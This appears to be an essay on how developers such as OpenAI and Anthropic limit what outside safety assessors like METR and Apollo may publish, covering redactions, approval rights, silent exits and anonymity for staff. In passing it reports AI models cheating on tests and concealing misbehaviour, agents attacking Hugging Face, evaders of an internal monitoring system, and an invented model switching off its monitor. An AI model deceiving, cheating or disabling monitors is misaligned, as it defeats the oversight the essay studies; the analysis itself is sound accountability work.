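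METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 and examined the labels more closely this time. Anthropic had made five redactions, four of them for "intellectual property protection". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR accepted all five redactions but thought that Anthropic could release some information from one of the passages with little downside. This kind of criticism is valuable because readers who cannot see the redacted text cannot make it, and because it makes a review more convincing than one that approves every label without comment.

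This arrangement gives readers good evidence that the redacted passages contain roughly what the labels claim. Readers also learn whether someone outside the company thinks the missing text affects the conclusions. They still have to trust the reviewer to be honest and balanced, and METR depends on developers for access. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic published the 2025 review even though its own team did not endorse every concern in it.

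Readers must also trust what the developer told the reviewer. Anthropic at first assured METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had hoped to check the company's answers against those of employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one such employee by publication. The mistake seems to have been innocent, but a reviewer with only this access would have had trouble detecting a deliberate lie.

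Comparing a full text with its redacted version also doesn't reveal information that was never in the full text. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR acknowledged that Anthropic had privately told it information that did not appear in the report, and that it had not examined whether each omission was appropriate. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions in that review. In November 2026, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to rely on METR's word for much more.

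### When rivals and the public need the same fact

The hardest redaction in the 2025 review concerned effective compute, an estimate of how much computation a developer would have needed to reach a given level of performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It therefore reflects better methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic argued partly from continuity with earlier models, and the growth in effective compute helped to rule out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Readers need the figure to judge that argument, but a rival could use it to estimate how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving.

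METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR estimates, but it did not include the figures. METR considered this appropriate, even though these estimates and some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. The public therefore knew that METR found the estimates reassuring, but METR could not directly verify them and nobody else outside Anthropic had confirmed them.

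A hypothetical example shows how much the alternatives would reveal. Suppose effective compute has grown fourfold since the previous model, and the developer's safety argument holds for any growth below sixfold. A rival already knows that the growth factor is between 1 and 16, so its highest estimate is 16 times its lowest. This ratio measures the rival's uncertainty.

| What the developer publishes | Can readers tell that growth is below sixfold? | Highest possible value divided by lowest, for a rival |
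|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 16 |
| "Moderate growth" | No | Close to 16 |
| Between 2 and 10 times | No | 5 |
| Between 3 and 5 times | Yes, if the range is accurate | 1.7 |
| Less than 6 times | Yes, if the limit is accurate | 6 |
| Less than 6 times, checked by an assessor | Yes, if the assessor is competent and honest | 6 |

Withholding or paraphrasing the figure protects the secret but leaves readers unable to check the argument. A range of 2 to 10 is a poor choice because a rival learns slightly more from it than from a simple limit, and readers still cannot judge whether the argument works. A range of 3 to 5 lets readers judge this but gives most of the secret away. The best option is usually to publish a limit at the point where the safety conclusion would change, and to have an assessor verify it from the training records. An assessor who only reads the developer's own estimate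 adds much less.

This approach only works if the developer can say where its conclusion would change, and few safety arguments are that precise today. A reader who thinks the danger begins at threefold growth learns little from being told that growth is below sixfold. Rivals can also combine the limits from successive reports to narrow down the true figures. In such cases the developer may have to show the number only to an assessor and let the assessor state how heavily the conclusion depends on it. If the conclusion depends heavily on the number and the assessor cannot verify it, readers should treat the safety claim as unproven, however good the reason for secrecy.

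Under Article 9, the Commission can disclose a genuine business secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. A figure that determines whether a model is safe enough to sell would be a strong candidate for disclosure. The redaction rules in California and New York contain no such exception, so a developer may make redactions necessary to protect a trade secret even when the public needs the information to judge the risk.

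## Who decides what a review publishes

A developer with a sound reason to keep something secret needs a way to keep it out of an assessor's report. Contracts can give it three rights for this purpose. A comment right lets the developer see a draft and respond to it, but the assessor decides whether to change anything. A redaction right lets the developer remove information in categories named in the contract, such as customer data. An approval right lets it block publication of a passage or the whole report.

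Suppose a draft contains this invented sentence: "The model, which the company trained on 60,000 chips, switched off its monitor in 31 of 200 tests, and staff took nine days to notice."

| Developer's power | What the developer can do | What readers may see |
|---|---|---|
| Comment right | Argue that two of the 31 cases were crashes, and publish a reply if the assessor disagrees | "29 of 200 tests" if the assessor accepts the correction, otherwise the original |
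| Right to redact hardware details | Remove the number of chips | The same sentence with "[hardware details removed]" in place of the number |
| Approval right | Refuse consent until the assessor changes or drops the sentence | "The model sometimes interfered with its monitor", or nothing |

Only the approval right lets the developer hide the nine days, but a redaction right can hide nearly as much if the contract names a broad enough category. "Hardware details" would let the developer remove one number, while "non-public information" would let it remove the entire sentence, since nobody outside the company knew any of it. A developer that can remove every fact can also offer to leave some in, in exchange for softer wording.

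Any of these powers can also delay a report if the contract sets no deadline. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Waiting is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for the nine days in the invented sentence, because no fix can change them.

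### Approval before publication

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the check. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

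OpenAI does not seem to have used this right to hide bad news. It let METR publish that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same test software. METR also reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, a conclusion based partly on internal incidents OpenAI had shared. But an informal understanding depends on the company's willingness to honour it when a finding is seriously damaging, and this case was a weak test of that because METR's overall verdict on the model was fairly reassuring.

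The terms OpenAI published in November 2025 gave it more control over publication than METR's understanding did. OpenAI wrote that it reviews and approves assessors' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. If OpenAI and an assessor disagree about what a test result means, OpenAI could use its power to approve "accuracy" to control the published conclusion.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released with this post go further and require an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything. They define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the assessor creates or discovers by using them, so every result from testing an unreleased model is confidential. The terms of the contract are also confidential, so an assessor would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had signed. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative,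 and individual contracts may differ.

These restrictions loosen when a model is released. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said that assessors who test a released model on their own may publish without its approval. Results from pre-release tests still need approval, and OpenAI has the final say on what appears in its system card, the document it publishes about a new model. One of the contract excerpts also ends the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses a piece of information, unless it is a trade secret.

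An assessor can therefore repeat some tests after release and publish the results freely. By then, however, the company has already decided to release the model. Repeating a test also cannot replace evidence from internal records or from a version of the model without safeguards, and it is not possible for a model that the company never releases.

METR is right that developers can reasonably check reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive details. But a narrow right to redact would be enough for that, and a right to comment would let OpenAI correct factual errors, so neither purpose requires the power to block conclusions.

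### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a developer and its assessors settled the text of a report. In July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for. They left out whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI therefore had considerable influence over the report before drafting began.

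The assessors expected to spend two days on site, starting on the evening of 29 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents' work, up from about 285 in the earlier set.

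These exchanges improved the report. For example, the assessors had thought that a name that recurred in the transcripts referred to a phase of a project, and they learned only on the last visit that it belonged to an agent. An assessor that published after two days would have printed that mistake, and readers would have been unable to spot it.

OpenAI had much more than a right to comment, though, and on paper it had close to a right of approval. It had agreed at the outset that the assessors could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could redact any non-public information, which covered almost everything they had learned on site.

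OpenAI's largest visible cut was to the agents' chains of thought. The assessors' private report quoted more than 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property. The assessors paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model responsible for most of the attack.

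A paraphrase gives readers the assessor's interpretation without the original words they would need to dispute it. This mattered more than usual here because the assessors were sometimes unsure what an excerpt meant, and they suspected that the AI agents they had used to search the transcripts might present the attackers' reasoning too charitably. Readers can check for this in the thirty excerpts but not in the paraphrases.

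OpenAI and the assessors tried to agree on wording for each redaction. In case they failed, the report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR told readers that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance covers only the cuts that the text does not mention. A cut that the text does mention may be very important, which a hurried reader could miss.

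METR had used almost the same formula in its report on four companies earlier in the year. An older method was to list the kinds of information that were missing. For example, Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that METR's evaluation of GPT-5 omitted details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Readers need both a list, to see where the gaps are, and a summary statement, to learn whether the assessor thinks the gaps matter.

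Neither method would have captured the edits to emphasis and tone that followed OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face draft. An assessor can move a finding from the first page to the fortieth, or replace "alarming" with "notable", without removing any facts. The assessors disclosed that they had made such changes, but not which findings the changes affected.

### Criticism and the assessors' defence

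The assessors admitted that a fear of deterring developers had affected their drafting, and a sceptic could reasonably go further. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could cut the text and could decline to invite the same people again. It also got a report it could call independent in return for about $400,000 worth of free model use, which the assessors needed to analyse so much data in six days.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost". If so, a developer can influence what an assessor publishes without making threats, because the assessor will already have considered whether it will be invited back.

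In reply, METR stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. It argued that outsiders are very valuable early in an investigation, and that developers who share information voluntarily should not suffer for it. The assessors had taken no payment, and OpenAI had answered their questions and provided more data when asked. The assessors called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

The best evidence for this defence is OpenAI's own report on the same incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared it with the outside assessors' report. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long, nearly all text, and left out even the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. The outside report was 91 pages long and quoted the agents at length. The public was better off with a redacted outside report than with OpenAI's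 account alone. But this does not show that the assessors had to accept such a broad redaction right, and later reviews tend to copy the terms of earlier ones as well as the access they gave.

Another exercise at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. It was reasonable to keep the details secret because the researchers had found ways around the monitoring, but telling readers whether OpenAI had removed something important would not have helped attackers.

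### The dispute of October 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors editorial freedom. Citing two people who knew of the negotiations, Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies had still been seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some assessors appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an assessor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

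Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Assessors it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the firms learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company.

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is a real concession compared with the November 2025 terms, but its value depends on the definition of "confidential". Under the definition in those earlier contracts, OpenAI could give up approval of the full text and still remove every result from an unreleased model.

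Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic published its terms for METR. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that it would give assessors deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
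| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the assessor may challenge the redactions publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gave customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of permitted redactions. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* added that the categories are fixed in advance. This matters because a company that can add a category after reading a draft has something close to an approval right.

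SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it broader rights afterwards. Some caution makes sense because nobody yet knows how well newcomers keep secrets, but Anthropic could show them less or redact more. An approval right also covers conclusions that contain no secrets, and an assessor that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason not to offend the company that decides.

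The same concern applies to Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. In mid-October Reuters described the partnership as still in progress, and Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited publication rights. If Anthropic applies its policy for new firms to Faculty, it will have an approval right over an assessor whose parent company is one of its business partners. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, so Faculty would have a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic.

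### The November agreements

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, announced on 16 November, differ considerably in what each assessor can see and publish. Boise State Public Radio reported that assessors may generally publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. The newsletter thezvi collected many of the specific terms from the companies' announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
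|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two public reports over four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
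| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The restriction on Transluce is the most worrying for readers because a developer may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on public models and badly on an internal one, the public would learn only about the good results.

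An assessor also cannot publish information it was not allowed to find, and a statement summarizing redactions would not cover that information. According to Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what it covers.

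Under the redaction rule Apollo obtained, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "simply" means that OpenAI needs a reason other than embarrassment, so an unfavourable passage can still be removed if it is also confidential.

In the invented sentence about the monitor, the rule would let the company ask Apollo to remove the number of chips. The company could not ask Apollo to remove the figure of nine days merely because it looks bad, although it might argue that its detection times are confidential. The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on the company's motive, and because almost anything in an internal system has some claim to confidentiality. A useful test is whether the finding still makes sense without the confidential detail. If it does, it should stay, however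 unfavourable it is.

Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR's summary statement on the Hugging Face report gave only a yes-or-no answer about importance. Apollo could be more specific and write, for example, that its conclusion about training rests mainly on evidence OpenAI removed, while its conclusion about monitoring does not. Readers could then lower their confidence in the first conclusion without dismissing the second. Apollo can make similar statements when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee has said.

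### Is a redaction right harmless if the assessor can flag it?

Developers can defend these arrangements by arguing that they need to remove secrets, and that their right to redact misleads nobody and does no harm as long as the assessor may tell readers that something important was removed. Some premises of this argument are sounder than others.

It assumes that the assessor can judge what is important. An assessor that has read the full text is well placed to say whether a missing passage affects its own conclusions, and METR's statement used that standard. But readers may have other questions. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used its internal model. That context may have mattered little to METR's conclusions, since METR's review did not cover what in training caused the behaviour. But it could be among the most important facts for someone who wants to know whether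 OpenAI's next model will behave the same way. METR noted this cut in the text, but its summary statement could have been the same if it had not. A better standard would also cover information that a reasonable reader would need to judge the risk.

The assessor must also be free to make the statement. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and the assessors negotiated how to describe individual redactions, while METR reserved the summary statement for important cuts on which they could not agree. This is sensible because a company can negotiate a description much more easily than a yes-or-no answer. It may also help readers, since a developer that wants to avoid a "yes" has a reason to redact less. But a contract can remove the assessor's freedom to make the statement, as the pilot on OpenAI's monitoring system showed, and an assessor that wants to be invited back may hesitate to use that freedom.

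Such hesitation can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers make an important cut in 300 of 1,000 reports and that assessors never raise a false alarm.

| Share of important cuts that assessors flag | Reports without a flag | Of those, reports with an important cut |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the contract forbids it | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| 60% | 820 | 120 (15%) |
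| 95% | 715 | 15 (2%) |

If assessors flag 95% of important cuts, a reader who sees no flag can be almost certain that nothing important is missing. If they flag only 60%, about one unflagged report in seven is missing something important. The reader cannot tell from the report how reliably its assessor flags cuts, so part of the value of a redaction summary statement depends on facts outside the document, such as who pays the assessor and what happened to the last assessor that complained.

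Developers can change a report by means other than redaction, contrary to another of the argument's assumptions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also influenced the report's scope, emphasis and tone. An assessor could partly address this problem by keeping the draft it first sent to the developer and disclosing every change to a conclusion or to its stated confidence. Disclosing every edit for clarity would give readers too much trivial detail.

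Even if all these premises held, a warning would not replace the missing evidence. METR's November report on Anthropic is the clearest example. It does not mislead readers about how much Anthropic removed, but other researchers cannot check METR's estimate of the acceleration or draw their own conclusions from the same data. That harm may be worth accepting to protect a real secret. Letting assessors flag redactions freely and honestly prevents deception, which makes a narrow right to redact tolerable. It does much less to make a broad right tolerable, since an assessor might then have to flag half the report.

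### A neutral person for disputes

When a developer and an assessor disagree about whether to cut something from the published review, there is good reason to let someone else decide. A developer with the final say can cut embarrassing findings by calling them intellectual property. An assessor with the final say may misjudge a secret's commercial value and publish it, and the secret can't be made confidential again.

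OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for oversight and dispute resolution, so the company accepts that disputes will arise. Such a protocol protects readers only if someone other than the developer can make the final decision. That person could be an expert whom neither side has employed, with a lawyer's help on trade secrets. They would read the disputed passage in full and decide only whether it belongs to a category named in the contract, whether the proposed label describes it fairly, and whether its removal is important enough to flag. They would have no say over the assessor's conclusions.

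Letting a neutral person see a developer's secrets adds only a small risk when several assessors have already seen them. Developers will still object, but the neutral person could read the passage on their premises. Delay is a more serious problem, especially for a report that should appear before a model's release. The contract could allow five working days for a ruling. If there were no ruling by then, the assessor would publish on time without the passage and mark the gap as disputed. The developer would then gain nothing by prolonging the dispute, and the secret would stay safe until the ruling.

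Finding a neutral arbiter may be the hardest part. Few people understand frontier AI well enough, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. If developers chose and paid the arbiter for each case, the arbiter would soon worry about future invitations, as METR does. A fixed term and a fee that does not depend on the number of cases would help. But no arbiter can make a developer invite an assessor back, so even an assessor that wins every dispute may choose its words with the next invitation in mind.

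## Anonymity for companies, reviewers and witnesses

Confidentiality keeps a fact from readers, while anonymity hides only the person or company behind it, and may hide them from some audiences but not others. If a report contains the sentence "an engineer told us the monitor was off for two weekends", the assessor may know the engineer's name while her employer, which could dismiss her, and the public do not.

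### Companies and the silent exit

The procedure behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gave companies some control over when their names appeared. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the work went through four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
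3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise the rest.
4. METR wrote one public report about all four companies and sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft to inform them, although it made minor corrections and additions in response to comments. Until a company approved the release of any of its non-public information, it could use the silent exit and leave without the public learning that it had taken part. The report names the four companies that stayed, but a particular fact about one of them could still be included without identifying the company.

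Readers usually lose less information when a fact is anonymised than when it is redacted. Someone who wants to know how AI agents misbehave across the industry can learn from an incident without knowing which company it happened at. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), companies had privately reported some of the incidents that METR studied. A company that expects to be named has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing incident that nobody else knows about. But a customer choosing between two developers needs the name, and so does a regulator deciding which one to inspect.

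Anonymity is also easy to lose with so few companies. Suppose a report on four companies says that an agent at one of them switched off a monitor. A reader guessing at random has a 25% chance of naming the right company. If the report adds that the agent was working on phone software, and only two of the four make phones, the chance rises to 50%. The other phone maker knows that the incident was not its own, so it can identify the company with certainty. It also has a grievance, because it is now under suspicion and can clear its name only by exposing its rival. An assessor should therefore check each detail against what the other participants know, as well as what the public knows.

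Silent exits create a different problem, because the companies that leave may be the ones readers most need to hear about. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers join a review. Three had two serious incidents each during the year, and the two riskiest had ten each. Each of those two has an independent 50% chance of leaving silently.

| Riskiest developers still in the report | Chance | Developers in the report | Average incidents per developer |
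|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 3 | 2.0 |
| One | 50% | 4 | 4.0 |
| Both | 25% | 5 | 5.2 |

One report in four omits both of the riskiest developers. Over many such reviews, the published average would be 3.8 incidents per developer, although the true figure is 5.2. Readers would think the industry safer than it is, even if every sentence in every report were accurate. If each of the two developers left with probability 80%, 64% of reports would omit both.

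METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It allowed withdrawal out of concern for good relationships. For the same reason, it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful assessor might drop such claims anyway. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a company has less reason to improve if nobody can see that it is behind.

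METR stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step towards a form of assessment that others could repeat. There is a reasonable case for the silent exit in a first attempt. If the two riskiest developers in the example would have refused to join without it, offering it means that at least one of them appears in three reports out of four, instead of neither ever appearing. The exit does harm only if the companies would have joined anyway. Nobody can observe what they would have done, but the case for the exit weakens once taking part becomes normal, because a refusal is then conspicuous.

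A later review could publish how many companies started and how many finished. This would correct the false impression, but with so few leading developers, readers could often guess who had left. An assessor also cannot announce that nobody left whenever that is true, because the absence of the announcement next time would reveal a departure. A better change would be to let companies leave silently only before the assessor delivers its private report. METR's pilot let a company read METR's findings and then decide whether to leave silently. With an earlier deadline, companies could still leave if the process turned out to be too intrusive, but not because they disliked the findings. Some would guess the findings from their own records, so the change would reduce the selection effect without removing it.

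### Reviewers and conflicts of interest

A reviewer may soften a criticism if the developer will know who made it, particularly if she hopes to work there one day. Anonymity would protect her from that pressure. It would also hide a conflict of interest, such as owning shares in a rival, which the developer has a fair claim to know about before the reviewer opens its records.

In embedded assessments the developer has to know who the reviewers are, because they work on its premises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI can screen the nonprofit's embedded staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before approving them. OpenAI's protocols for assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. This screening is legitimate, but a company that can reject people without giving a reason can also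 use it to keep out its sharpest critics. The company should have to tell the assessor organisation what the conflict is, so that the organisation can answer the objection or send someone else.

Anonymity is more practical for reviewers who only read documents, such as an expert who checks another assessor's draft. Scientific journals have long used anonymous reviewers, and some have tested what happens when reviewers sign their reports. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal*. Each paper went to two reviewers, one of whom had to agree to be named to the authors. In the 113 papers for which editors' ratings were available, the identified reviewers scored 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the anonymous ones 3.06. Neither the scores nor the reviewers'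 recommendations differed significantly. But 35% of those asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

Walsh, Rooney and colleagues (2000), in *Open peer review*, got a less neutral result at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. They asked reviewers whether they would sign their reports, and 76% agreed. They then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by those who had agreed. Reviewers who signed wrote better and more courteous reports, but they also recommended publication more often. The trial cannot show how the 24% who refused would have behaved if they had been made to sign, and they may have been those with the most to fear.

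These trials suggest that naming reviewers does not make their reports worse, though it may make them kinder, and that it drives some reviewers away. A body that needed ten reviewers would have to approach about 13 people at the first trial's lower refusal rate and 15 or 16 at the higher one. A medical journal can easily find the extra people, but it is harder in AI safety, where CNBC (2026) counted fewer than 50 full-time staff at METR, one of the best-known evaluators. The trials probably also understate the pressure on a safety reviewer. The author of a psychiatry paper can seldom do much to help or harm a reviewer's career, whereas a large developer can offer the reviewer a job or refuse access to its models. Editors rating a report also cannot easily detect criticisms that the reviewer chose to leave out.

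For most safety reviews, the sensible compromise is to tell the developer who the reviewers are but not who wrote each passage. The assessor organisation would sign the report as a whole and take responsibility for it. If a document reviewer needs full anonymity, someone independent of the developer could check her finances and past employment, and the report could disclose any remaining conflict of interest, such as one reviewer having worked for the developer until two years earlier. The developer would have to trust the person who did the check, which is easier to accept if both sides chose that person.

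### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have more to lose than companies or reviewers, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn of 2026 shows. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

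Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter described in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the dismissed researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

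OpenAI rejected the charge of retaliation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

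Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, which is normal for an employer, and thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company did not say whether it had told the three what the further breach was. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may have been justified, since no company can let staff ignore its confidentiality rules whenever the recipient is a safety organisation. Either way, employees who cannot find out what broke the rules will also avoid conduct that the rules allow. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

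Anonymity could not have protected Korbak, because OpenAI knew he was talking to METR. Someone in his position needs written rules, agreed before the review starts, on what he may share with the assessors and whom to ask when he is unsure. If the company later accuses him of breaking those rules, he also needs the specific allegation in writing, just as a developer asks for when a review goes against it. Anonymity is more useful to an employee who has no official role in the review but has seen something the assessors have missed.

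### What Apollo may publish from staff conversations

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI tightly limits what Apollo can publish from such an employee. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo may publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. OpenAI has a process for giving assessors statements about things they have learned informally, according to Boise State Public Radio.

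Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for two weekends. Apollo can publish the claim if OpenAI confirms it, or if Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and the logs are missing, Apollo cannot publish it. But Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions essential to the pilot.

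The rule has a sound purpose. Employees can misremember or repeat office rumours, and a false claim from an insider is especially damaging because readers assume that insiders know. Independent proof and attestation both remove that danger, but attestation leaves the decision to the company that the claim would embarrass. When the only evidence is what someone said in a meeting, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. The three dismissed researchers argued that the terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted hidden, and they have a point about claims of this kind. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused, but they could not tell whether it refused because the claim was false, because it was secret or because it was true and damaging.

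Asking for attestation can also expose the employee. If only three approved staff knew about the monitor and Apollo spoke to one of them on Tuesday, OpenAI can work out who talked when Apollo asks about the monitor on Wednesday. Apollo can reduce this risk by asking for records instead of confirmation. It could request the monitoring logs for the whole quarter, which it might have wanted anyway, and find the two weekends there. Nobody at OpenAI would then need to know that an employee had told Apollo about them.

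### How pilots report their mistakes to NASA

Aviation has a system that protects people who report safety problems, set up after a crash in the United States. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports instead.

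A pilot who files a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gives a name and contact details. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions. They then return the identifying part of the form, stamped with the date, and remove names and other identifying details before the report enters a public database. The report is confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. This is better than a tip from someone the analysts can't contact, because they can clear up misunderstandings before they remove the name.

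The FAA also gives pilots a reason to report. It will not use the reports to punish them, and if it learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who can show the stamped strip. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it, normally within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. If it covered deliberate violations, a pilot could break a rule on purpose and avoid the penalty by filing a report.

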